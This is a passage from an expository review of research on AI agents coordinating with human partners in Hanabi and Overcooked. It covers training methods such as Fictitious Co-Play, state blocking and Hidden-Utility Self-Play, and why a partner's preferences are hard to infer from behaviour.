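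The 2025 results change the interpretation of the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in two ways. People rated agents trained by off-belief learning among the highest, so they do not object to learned partners as such. They also gave SmartBot and Other-Play comparable ratings, whereas the 2021 ratings were far apart. A different mix of players could account for some of that change, because most of the 2021 players were experienced and the novices had rated the two agents about equally. The 2025 study does not change the broader finding that a team's score is a poor guide to how a person feels about the partner.

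### Ratings of a partner's goals

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (April 2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues published two questionnaires for judging a partner, which they had tried out on Hanabi players. Each of 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. Piers's rules come from human play. Rainbow learned the game by playing with Piers, and agents that train with a single partner often do badly with anyone else.

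Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 6. These are the average ratings:

| | Another person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How cooperative the partner seemed** | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| **Sense of being a team** | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| **The partner's contribution and support** | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| **The participant's own contribution and support** | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

On the cooperativeness scale, Piers differed from a human partner by 0.23 standard deviations and from Rainbow by 1.22. After the games but before the questionnaire, participants learned whether their partner was human. Opinions about machines may therefore explain some of the gap between Piers and a person, but they can't explain the larger gap between Piers and Rainbow, since both are machines.

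Attig and colleagues have not yet compared these ratings with task performance, so it is unclear how far the ratings depart from the score. Participants may have disliked Rainbow partly because they lost with it. Their ratings of their own contribution barely changed from partner to partner. In the games with Rainbow, those who thought the agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher.

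Participants rated whether their partner put the shared goal first, which bears directly on the difference between goals and conventions. Human partners averaged 3.7, Piers 3.1 and Rainbow 2.2. But Hanabi gives every player the same goal, and Rainbow had no competing aim. Participants were also unusually unsure of their answers, and Attig and colleagues think the question may have been impossible to answer in this game. Most likely, participants gave a partner that was hard to work with low marks for everything, including its motives. If so, people can mistake poor coordination for a conflict of goals, just as someone watching strangers with incompatible codes might.

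Attig and colleagues dropped another statement from the final questionnaire, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches to achieving the goal. The statement was close to a measure of conventions, but it barely distinguished good partners from bad ones when the partner was a person or Piers. Without it, the questionnaire has no item that separates a partner with a different method from one with a different aim, so poor ratings could reflect either.

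### Do people just prefer familiar conventions?

SmartBot may have been popular in 2021 because its hints mean roughly what an experienced player expects, since programmers often base rule-based agents on what good players do. Players who have learned a set of conventions, such as the H-group's, have more to lose when a partner ignores them. If so, a rating is just another changed-convention check that uses a questionnaire instead of a score.

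The difference between experts and novices supports this explanation, as does an earlier experiment by Liang and colleagues, which Fukushima and colleagues describe. In 246 completed surveys, 41 per cent of people thought their partner was human when the agent chose hints for what they implied, compared with 24 per cent when it chose hints for how much information they gave. Evidently people notice how a partner hints and judge the partner by it.

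But familiarity cannot fully explain people's preferences. The agents that people rated highly in 2025 included level 1 of off-belief learning, which takes hints literally and uses almost no conventions. People can apparently get on well with a partner that doesn't know their conventions, provided it doesn't impose strange ones of its own or fail to use their hints. Experts don't all share the same conventions either. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), a paper on training an agent to stay close to human play, reports that expert players scored surprisingly low when they played with a varied group of strangers.

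The complaint about the discarded card shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose Ann tells Ben that a card is green, meaning "play this", and Ben discards it. If the green stack is empty and Ben knows only the card's colour, he has misread a convention, and a player used to other conventions might have done the same. If he also knows from earlier hints that the card is a 1, discarding it is a poor move whatever Ann's hint meant. Both discards would look equally careless to Ann, and she might click "questionable" each time.

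A follow-up study could tell participants what the agent's hints mean before they play. If Other-Play's ratings then rose to match SmartBot's, unfamiliar conventions would be the likely cause of its lower ratings. If they stayed low, participants would presumably be objecting to something else about its play. Siu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that later studies vary what participants know about their partners and let them play more games with each partner. Either change would help to explain the low ratings.

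### Wanting to be understood

The preference for SmartBot may be worth respecting even if familiarity explains much of it. The participant who scored 70 with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot wanted SmartBot as a partner. Someone playing for fun may care more about having their hints understood than about finishing a few more stacks. A partner that follows a familiar convention gives that person part of what they want from the game, besides helping them score.

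In experiments outside Hanabi, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had participants play an episode with an agent and then asked whether they would play the next round with it or alone. Participants' perceptions of the agent predicted their choice better than its objective performance did. The ratings therefore suggest that people have preferences that the score doesn't measure and that affect what they do, not only how they answer questionnaires.

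These results do not show that any of the agents had learned what people wanted. When people liked an agent, its habits happened to suit them. SmartBot follows fixed rules, and off-belief learning trains agents on the game score. None of the agents saw the questionnaires, and nothing in their rules or training would make them behave differently with a person who valued clear hints than with one who valued points.

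A designer could improve the ratings without making the agent respond to what its partner wants. Siu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that developers might block obvious mistakes or increase the penalty for moves that destroy trust. An agent trained that way might be a much better partner, but it would be pursuing a revised score, because the researchers would have found out what people tend to want and written it into the reward. It would still play carefully with someone who enjoyed wild gambles and didn't mind a wasted card.

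The changed-goal check would require partners who want different things. One participant might like plain hints that are easy to follow, and another might enjoy being trusted to work out a finesse. The agent would have to find out which kind of partner it had and adapt, even when the other style would score higher. *Human-Regularized Search and Learning* suggests, as future work, adapting an agent to each player over repeated games. That would be a useful start, though a model of how someone plays need not include what they enjoy.

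Questionnaires can be more informative when the partner's aim can differ from the user's. In a second study, Attig and colleagues asked 182 people to correct factual errors in encyclopaedia articles with different versions of a chatbot. One version helped with the corrections but also simplified the text without being asked, which conflicted with the user's goal. A question about whether the chatbot put the shared goal first has a clear meaning in that case, because the chatbot visibly did something the user had not wanted.

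## Overcooked with human partners and one shared score

Hanabi players take turns and can stop to think about what a hint meant. In Overcooked, two cooks work in the same kitchen at the same time, so each has to guess the other's next move from where they walk and what they carry. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified research version of the commercial video game.

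To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The players can't send each other messages. At every step, each player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example by putting an onion in a pot.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens:

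- *Cramped Room* is so small that the players easily get in each other's way.
- *Coordination Ring* has a circular corridor, so the players need to go round it in the same direction.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each player a separate area. One can fill the pots more quickly, and the other can deliver more quickly.
- *Forced Coordination* puts the players where neither can make and serve a soup alone, so they have to pass items across a counter.
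- *Counter Circuit* has a long way round. Passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them, though this is not obvious at first.

Going clockwise round the ring is a convention, because anticlockwise would work equally well if both players did it. Letting the better-placed player deliver the soup is more efficient than having the other player do it. An Overcooked score depends on both kinds of choice and on how well each player cooks.

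### Self-play agents in a kitchen with people

Carroll and colleagues started from the fact that a player benefits from an opponent's mistakes in a competitive game, while a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game hurt the whole team. Suppose one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the agent gets a dish and serves the soup, but the person goes for a dish instead. An agent that expects the person to follow the best plan will also fetch a dish, and nobody will bring the onion.

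To train an agent for human partners, the researchers collected 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They divided the games into two sets and trained a program on each to imitate the players. They then trained the new agent with one program and tested it with the other, which served as a human proxy.

For comparison, they trained agents by self-play and by population-based training, in which a group of agents practise together and modified copies of the best replace the worst. Both kinds scored very well with the partners they had trained with but far worse with the proxy, often no better than a program that only imitated people. The agent that had practised with a human model did much better.

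The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (*p* < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two.

The failures looked like mismatched habits. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents moved as if traffic on each part of the route went in only one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for a soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. The agents and people shared the goal of making more soup, so these agents failed the changed-convention check.

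People narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The score from such a game partly measures how well the person adapts. A proxy that never adapts cannot help an agent this way, which may be why the differences were larger in simulation.

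### Practising with beginners and experts

Collecting human games takes time and money. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, described a method called Fictitious Co-Play that needs none:

1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. They may settle into different habits.
2. Save copies of each agent at several stages of its training.
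3. Put all the copies in a pool and stop them from learning any further.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn from the pool, rewarding it for the score they achieve together.

With *J* again standing for a team's expected score, Fictitious Co-Play looks for a policy π that maximises

*J*(π, ρ), averaged over every partner ρ in the pool.

The pool partners cannot change, so the new agent must do all the adapting. Fully trained partners might take different routes, but they would all be experts. The older copies add partners of lower skill, as *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains. An early copy might carry an onion around aimlessly, and a later one might cook reliably but slowly. The new agent therefore learns what to do when help doesn't arrive on time.

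When paired with unfamiliar agents or with people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play, population-based training or play with a human model. People also strongly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners. Preferences matched scores in Overcooked, but in Hanabi people sometimes preferred the partner they scored lower with.

### Blocked positions and unfamiliar kitchens

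Self-play agents in a pool differ from one another only by chance. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (May 2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues proposed a way to make practice partners differ on purpose. During training, the program selects a situation in the game, such as a player standing at a particular spot, and deducts points from the practice partners when they come close to it, so they have to find another way to make soup. Blocking a different situation produces a different routine.

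Some situations, such as picking up a dish, are essential, so the program estimates how much each block would reduce the partners' score and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones. The agent that will play with people trains half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself. Its own reward contains no penalty, and it isn't told which situation is blocked.

Kang and colleagues trained each method ten times and compared the results. In each cell, the first figure is the average score with a copy of the same agent, and the second is the average with an agent from a separate run of the same method:

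| | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 500 / 499 | 498 / 479 | 500 / 493 |

In Forced Coordination, self-play agents lost 95 per cent of their score when they changed partners. Fictitious Co-Play agents lost almost nothing in most kitchens, but their scores were often modest to begin with. An agent whose score barely drops with a new partner is therefore not necessarily a good teammate.

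The researchers also tested seven methods with 40 people. Each person played a 60-second game with every method in every kitchen, without knowing which agent was which. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". Across the kitchens, teams with a state-blocking agent averaged 2.9 deliveries a game, compared with 1.4 for Fictitious Co-Play and 1.2 for self-play. In one Counter Circuit game, the self-play agent ignored an ingredient that a person passed over the counter, while the state-blocking agent in the same situation took it and finished the soup.

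#### Changing the kitchen as well as the cook

All these agents trained in the kitchens where they were later tested. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of working, closer to those people use. In *InfiniteKitchen*, Jha (2024) trained self-play agents in varied kitchens, using a program that can generate billions of solvable ones. This helped the agents work with new partners, even though each had practised only with itself.

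Zhang, Liang and colleagues (November 2026) combined variety in partners with variety in kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a pool of self-play agents across many generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each agent. A new agent then practised with this pool, again in many kitchens. It also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on its partner's actions.

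A simpler game showed why training in varied surroundings may not be enough. Two players score only when both stand on the same one of two goals, much as in the lever game. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well when the goals moved, but their scores fell when they met a new partner. With new positions and a new partner, they earned about half as much as the agent trained with varied positions and varied partners. In Coordination Ring too, some agents in the pool preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise, even though they had trained in many kitchens.

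Seventy-three people each played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The new agent had the highest average score although, unlike four of the other five, it had never trained in either kitchen. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Because they played only one short game with each agent, the study measures how well strangers work together at first, not how a partnership develops.

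Neither 2026 study tested the other's agent, so their results don't show which method is better. Both give good evidence that varied training helps an agent pass the changed-convention check with both people and programs.

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) used longer partnerships. Its agent, also called CooT, chooses its moves using a record of its last five games with a partner, without further training. In a version of Coordination Ring, 36 people each played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points and the next best agent 53.0, and half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner.

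### Kitchens where two cooks can ignore each other

The last row of the state-blocking table is a reason for caution about Overcooked scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents scored 500 with themselves and 499 with separately trained partners, even though they have the most trouble with unfamiliar partners elsewhere. Their conventions may have matched, but the layout suggests that they hardly needed any, since each player has a separate area and can work without much help.

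*Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) also describes easier kitchens where two agents can work in different areas with little interaction, and harder ones where they have to negotiate narrow passages. Wang and colleagues found that simple methods often did well enough when players could act independently. In simulations in Sheng and Paleja's *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), self-play beat every more elaborate method in the two-player version of Asymmetric Advantages, averaging 800.9 while the researchers' own method averaged 775.7. A high average across several kitchens can therefore be mistaken for evidence of coordination when it mostly reflects an agent's ability to cook.

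Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents failed with new partners largely because they had met too few of the game's possible situations in training. For example, an agent that has only trained with a partner who takes onions straight to the pot may never have seen an onion left on a counter. If a new partner leaves one there, the agent may do something useless, even though it hasn't misunderstood any signal. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

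If they are right, varied partners help mainly by exposing an agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. They had also tested a planning program, which can calculate a move from any situation, and its score fell sharply with the human proxy too. Much of the fall seemed to occur because the program planned for a partner who moves as efficiently as possible, and people are much slower. But they could run this comparison in only two kitchens.

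*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also reports direct evidence that participants in an Overcooked study followed several different conventions. A policy that matched ordinary self-play behaved well in only half of the situations where a particular convention mattered. So unfamiliar situations probably explain much, but not all, of the trouble in the original kitchens. Whether an agent fails because of an unfamiliar situation or a mismatched convention matters less to a tester than to a designer, because either way it has failed with a partner who shares its goal.

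Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 as a replacement that gives the players more to communicate. Each game has a randomly chosen recipe. One player can see it on an indicator, as CoGrid's *Overcooked V2* explains, while the other has to infer it from the first player's behaviour or signals. In some kitchens, players can press a button that reveals the recipe, which allows grounded play, like a literal hint in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues contrast the button with arbitrary signals whose meaning the players would have to agree on. Gessler and colleagues showed that even an agent that had practised in all the relevant situations did not coordinate well in the new game.

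The hidden recipe is a fact about the order, and both players score by getting it right. It is a little like a hidden preference in that one player knows what to cook and the other must find out. The second player has the same role as the receiver in the signalling game. Its success shows that it can learn which soup the team needs, but doesn't show that it would cook a soup its partner wanted if the score did not reward it.

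### Does a good teammate need a model of its partner?

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested when an agent that works well with many partners has learned something about each of them. They divided the work in Overcooked into preparing ingredients and serving soup, and partners differed in how quickly they could do each job. The agent had a memory and a reward for soup, but no instruction to learn about its partner.

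In the main version, the agent could tell its partner which job to do. It learned to give partners the job they were faster at, including partners with speeds it had not met in training. It also delivered more soup than an agent without memory or one trained with a single partner.

To find out what the agent remembered, the researchers used linear probes, simple programs that tried to read the partner's speed at a job from the numbers in the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than they would have with random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner.

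When the researchers took away the agent's power to assign jobs, the probes recovered much less information about partners' speeds from its memory, even less than from the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. The agent had met the full range of partners and had seen them do both jobs, but it could do little with information about their speeds. An agent seems to learn about its partner when the knowledge would change what it does.

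A probe can find information that an agent never uses, so the researchers also changed the partner halfway through some games. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the reverse. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to serving, and the agent's memory changed accordingly. This makes it much more likely that the agent used the information to make decisions.

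In another experiment, the agent could see only its own square and what it was holding. It averaged 9.43 soups with partners who ranged from competent to erratic, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. An agent can apparently adapt to a partner it cannot see by tracking what happens to its own work.

Good teamwork doesn't always require such knowledge. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster than usual, it settled on a strategy that ignored its partner. Results from the state-blocking study also suggest that explicitly predicting the partner matters less than varied practice. Across the five kitchens, the average score with separately trained partners fell from 279 to 226 without the part that predicts the partner's next move, and to 126 without the blocked practice partners.

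Even the successful models in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment represented only a partner's ability, meaning how fast the partner could prepare ingredients or serve soup. All partners worked toward the same goal, so the agent had no differences in goals to model.

### A slow cook, a stubborn cook and a cook with other plans

The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained adapts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it is holding an onion, the upper pot has two onions, and the nearer pot on the right has one. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, leaving the partner to bring the next one, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to fill the upper pot so that at least one soup will cook.

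Zhang and colleagues could infer a partner's stage of training from the agent's memory, and their inferences became more accurate as a game went on. With human partners, the agent's estimate loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience the partners reported. The researchers note that the memory captures a partner's broad skill but not their detailed intentions.

Suppose the partner is a child who is learning the game and wants to put in the last onion without help. The child plays much like a poorly trained agent, so this agent would probably fill the upper pot itself. That would raise the score and suit a slow cook who wants more soup, but it would be the wrong response to the child. If the child also insisted on walking anticlockwise, the agent might learn to walk that way too and avoid every collision. It would then have adapted to the child's skill and habits without helping with what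 the child wanted.

The training methods described here give an agent no reason to account for a partner's preferences. Partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool differ in skill and routine, but all learned to maximise the same soup score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) points out that the agent can disrupt a person who would rather cook with tomatoes than onions. Testing the agent with more partners from the same pool would not reveal this problem.

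State blocking is slightly closer to a changed-goal check, because its practice partners lose points for approaching certain situations and so have a reason to avoid them. But the agent's score doesn't include those losses, so it would rise if the agent forced a partner into a blocked position and delivered an extra soup.

CooT learned from games with partners that had hidden rewards of their own. To test how fast it could adjust, Wang and colleagues switched it between partners with different preferences. One disliked standing still, another liked it, and a third strongly disliked picking up dishes. CooT took one to six games to reach its usual score with a new partner. It adapted to behaviour caused by a preference, and this could be a first step towards learning the preference itself.

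The measure of success was still the number of soups delivered. If a partner refuses to pick up dishes, an agent that maximizes soup deliveries has to fetch them anyway, so it can satisfy the partner's preference without giving it any weight. To distinguish this agent from one that does give it weight, a tester would have to score the partner's hidden reward too and find a case where satisfying it meant delivering fewer soups.

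An agent that improves teamwork can work against a partner with other plans. Sheng and Paleja trained an agent to recognise how a team is working and steer it towards patterns that had earned high scores. They tested it with 30 people, ten of them playing alone with an agent and the rest in pairs. With two people and one agent in Forced Coordination, teams averaged 479.1 points, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 for two rival methods. Participants still trusted machine teammates less than human ones. This steering helps people who want to make as much soup as possible, but if someone left the high-scoring routine on purpose, the agent would try to bring the team back to it.

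## Overcooked when the partner wants something other than the score

One reason people leave a high-scoring routine is that they would rather cook something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) presents a method for training agents to work with such partners. Its example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the team can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup earns more over a whole game.

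When the researchers trained a Fictitious Co-Play agent in this kitchen, all its practice partners settled on onion soup. If someone then put tomatoes in the pot, the trained agent added onions and ruined the soup.

### A reward that only the partner knows

The new method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives the game two reward functions. The task reward, *R*ₜ, is the official score for soup. The hidden reward, *R*ₕ, represents what the partner wants, and only the partner observes it. Write *J*(*a*, *b* | *R*) for the expected total of reward *R* when the agent plays policy *a* and the partner plays policy *b*. The game is in equilibrium when

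*a* maximises *J*(*a*, *b* | *R*ₜ) given *b*, and *b* maximises *J*(*a*, *b* | *R*ₕ) given *a*.

The number of possible hidden rewards is enormous, so Yu and colleagues used simple ones that attach a weight to each kind of event in the kitchen and add up the results. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw the weights at random. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20 to the partner, picking up an onion −5, 0 or 5, and delivering a soup −10 or 0. Some partners even gain 10 for spoiling a soup.
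2. Train 36 such partners, each alongside a teammate that maximises the task reward.
3. Keep the 18 that behave most differently from one another.
4. Add 18 partners that learned from the ordinary score, which are early, middle and late copies of six agents.
5. Train a new agent with partners drawn from this pool of 36, and reward it for the task score.

To compare two partners in step 3, a program counts how often each kind of event happens in their games. It divides each count by the highest count for that event among all the partners, then adds up the differences between the two. Suppose one partner places 12 tomatoes and picks up four dishes, while the other places no tomatoes and picks up two dishes. If 12 and four are the highest counts, tomatoes add 1 to the total difference and dishes add 0.5. The program starts with one partner and repeatedly adds whichever differs most from those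 it has already kept. The selection is needed because many different hidden rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour. When the researchers kept all 36 random partners, the agent's average score with a human proxy in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to about 84.

For a first test, the researchers wrote partners with fixed routines that differed from everything in the pool. They compared the new agent with Fictitious Co-Play and with two variants of it that encourage more variety among practice partners. These are the average scores:

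| What the partner keeps doing | Fictitious Co-Play | Two variants | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Putting tomatoes in the pot (Distant Tomato)** | 15.6 | 20.1 and 23.3 | 277.9 |
| **Putting tomatoes in the pot half the time, delivering soup the other half (Distant Tomato)** | 177.9 | 180.4 and 164.8 | 234.6 |
| **Putting onions on the counters (Counter Circuit)** | 63.7 | 88.9 and 82.0 | 107.5 |
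| **Putting dishes on the counters (Counter Circuit)** | 57.0 | 53.0 and 57.2 | 78.5 |

With the partner that only placed tomatoes, the older methods managed about one soup a game and the new one about fourteen. The last two rows are harder to interpret. A partner that covers the counters with onions earns no points by doing so, and the score doesn't measure whether the agent left the onions there. In Counter Circuit, onions on the counter are convenient to cook with, so an agent that cleared them into the pots would have scored well by undoing its partner's work.

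### Free play and scored games with 60 volunteers

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 people, 12 for each of five kitchens. In the first stage, participants played freely with four agents for as long as they liked, then ranked the agents by how much they had helped. In the second, they played 24 games and were told to score as high as possible.

People ranked the new agent first in four kitchens but preferred a Fictitious Co-Play variant in Coordination Ring. Free play is the better test of whether an agent suits people who want different things, since participants could try anything they liked. But the results from this stage are rankings and comments, which don't show how often people achieved what they were trying to do.

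The researchers counted ingredient placements in the scored games. In Distant Tomato, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a pot already started with tomatoes an average of 1.41 times, while the other three agents never did. The new agent also made fewer wrong placements, such as adding an onion to such a pot, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others.

This is good evidence that the agent can go along with a plan that the older agents ruin. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because everyone had been told to aim for points and more than 90 per cent of the volunteers had never played Overcooked. A newcomer may fetch tomatoes because they like tomato soup, or because they haven't yet noticed that onion soup is worth more points. The new agent also didn't score higher overall in this kitchen. It averaged 332 points in one starting position and 306 in the other, compared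 with 351 and 321 for Fictitious Co-Play, though scores varied so much between games that these differences may be due to chance.

### Two tomatoes and an onion

The final agent learns to maximise

*J*(π, ρ | *R*ₜ), averaged over every partner ρ in the pool.

The hidden reward determines how a practice partner behaves, but it is not part of the agent's objective. The agent adds a third tomato because that makes the soup worth 20 points, while an onion would make it worthless.

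In Distant Tomato, training bonuses also taught the agent more directly to finish other people's tomato soups and not to start its own. It received 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying one, and 5 for placing a tomato well. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. Designers usually phase out such bonuses by the end of training, but Yu and colleagues only halved them. The bonuses don't explain the agent's lead over the other methods, which seem to have trained with the same ones but had practice partners that gave them few tomato soups to finish.

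Doing what a partner wants can also lower the score. Suppose Mia likes soup made from two tomatoes and an onion. She has already made and served it twice on her own, earning no points. Now the pot holds two tomatoes, and the agent is standing next to it with both ingredients in reach.

| The agent adds | Points for the team | Mia gets the soup she wants |
|---|---|---|
| **A tomato** | 20 | No |
| **An onion** | 0 | Yes |

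An agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play has every incentive to add the tomato, no matter how well it understands Mia. A value-aligned agent would add the onion, but the volunteer study's tally of placements would count that as a mistake.

More generally, suppose an agent maximises *R*ₜ + λ*R*ₕ, where λ is the weight it gives to its partner's wishes. If the soup is worth *h* to Mia, the agent adds the onion when λ*h* exceeds 20. Hidden-Utility Self-Play sets λ to 0, so better information about Mia can never change this choice. Designers could easily train with a higher λ, because they wrote the practice partners' hidden rewards themselves. The agent would then have a reason to work out what each partner wanted.

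If an agent adds the tomato, a tester still has to find out whether it failed to recognise Mia's wish or gave it no weight. The tester could train another agent by the same method in a kitchen where mixed soup pays 20 points. If that agent adds the onion for Mia and a tomato for someone who makes plain tomato soup, the method can teach an agent to read the wish, and the original agent probably recognised Mia's wish but gave it no weight.

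### Wish or mistake?

Mia might instead be a beginner who doesn't know that mixed soup earns nothing, in which case the tomato would be the more helpful choice. Her behaviour so far fits both explanations, and a theorem in the same paper helps explain why it is hard to choose between them.

Yu and colleagues proved that for any fixed policy, there is a hidden reward that makes it an equilibrium choice for the partner. The proof lets the agent respond to the policy as well as it can, then treats the agent as part of the kitchen. That leaves a problem with only one decision-maker, and it is possible to work backwards from the partner's choices to rewards that would justify them. As in off-belief learning, the partner in the proof chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α), with α in place of *T* and *Q* now measuring hidden reward. If Mia fetches a tomato four times as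 often as an onion in some situation, then

*Q*(tomato) − *Q*(onion) = α ln 4, or about 1.39α.

Her behaviour determines this gap, but not the rewards that produce it. In the proof, the most likely action in each situation can have any reward, as long as the other rewards are set to fit it. Mia might enjoy picking tomatoes, for example, or only care about the soup at the end. Hidden rewards can generate any fixed way of playing, which helps a designer who needs varied practice partners. But for someone trying to learn what Mia wants, infinitely many answers fit her behaviour.

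The theorem assumes that the partner is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever process turns wishes into actions, including all its biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. All of these accounts predict that Mia will add an onion to two tomatoes:

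| What Mia wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| **Mixed soup** | She does what gets her the soup she wants |
| **As many points as possible** | She plans sensibly but believes that mixed soup pays |
| **To avoid mixed soup** | She always does the opposite of what would serve her wishes |
| **Nothing in particular** | She follows a fixed sequence of ingredients |

The pair in the third row can always be constructed, although it seems absurd. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as *p* would treat its negative, then −*p* applied to −*R* gives exactly the same actions as *p* applied to *R*. Likewise, in the signalling game, changing both the goal and the expected code left the sender's signals unchanged.

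Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't reject such accounts for being complicated if complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. A sensible planner and its negative have descriptions of nearly the same length. Some useless accounts are among the simplest of all, including one in which the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. A realistic account has to describe human biases in detail, which probably makes it longer, though the researchers argue for this last step without proving it.

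More observation won't help either, because the observer in this setup already knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People still judge one another's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. An AI system would need some too. The result leaves room for inferring preferences, but an agent that claims to have learned someone's wishes from behaviour has also relied on a theory of that person's mistakes.

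### Assumptions and data that help

The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what serves their wishes, with some randomness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists have built on this assumption. In its largest example, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how people weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The estimates improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, so drivers evidently choose sensibly enough for the assumption to be useful.

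Beginners are a harder case because they are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if we assume only that a learner's total losses grow slowly compared with the time it spends learning, we can recover its favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. For example, someone who always takes tomatoes never shows how much they would mind an onion. If we also assume that people follow the exponential rule above, choosing better options more often, then how often they take onions reveals how strongly they prefer tomatoes. But that rule requires the learner to know exactly how good each option is, which beginners don't.

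Experiments can provide information that watching cannot. Suppose Mia keeps walking to the tomato bin on the left. She may want tomato soup, or she may have a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) describe the distinction that psychologists use: a goal-directed action usually changes when its outcome loses value, while a habit can persist. A tester could therefore wait until Mia has had enough of tomato soup. Swapping the bins would separate two kinds of habit:

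| Why Mia goes to the tomatoes | After the bins swap places | After she has had enough tomato soup |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants tomato soup** | She follows the tomatoes | She stops |
| **She has a habit of turning left** | She turns left and finds onions | She keeps turning left |
| **She has a habit of reaching for tomatoes** | She follows the tomatoes | She keeps fetching them |

These predictions are for clear cases. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues warn that a tester will mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if the outcome hasn't really lost its value. For example, Mia might still want one more bowl of soup. The difference matters for a helper that could move the tomatoes closer, which would please Mia if she wanted the soup but do nothing for her if she turned left out of habit. Hidden-Utility Self-Play doesn't have to distinguish the two cases, because Mia will start the same soups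 either way.

Interventions can also expose some errors in how people judge results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses users who learn from experience but misperceive it. Suppose two options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and a user fails to notice half of all successes. That user will behave exactly like an accurate user whose options succeed 40 and 20 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two users apart.

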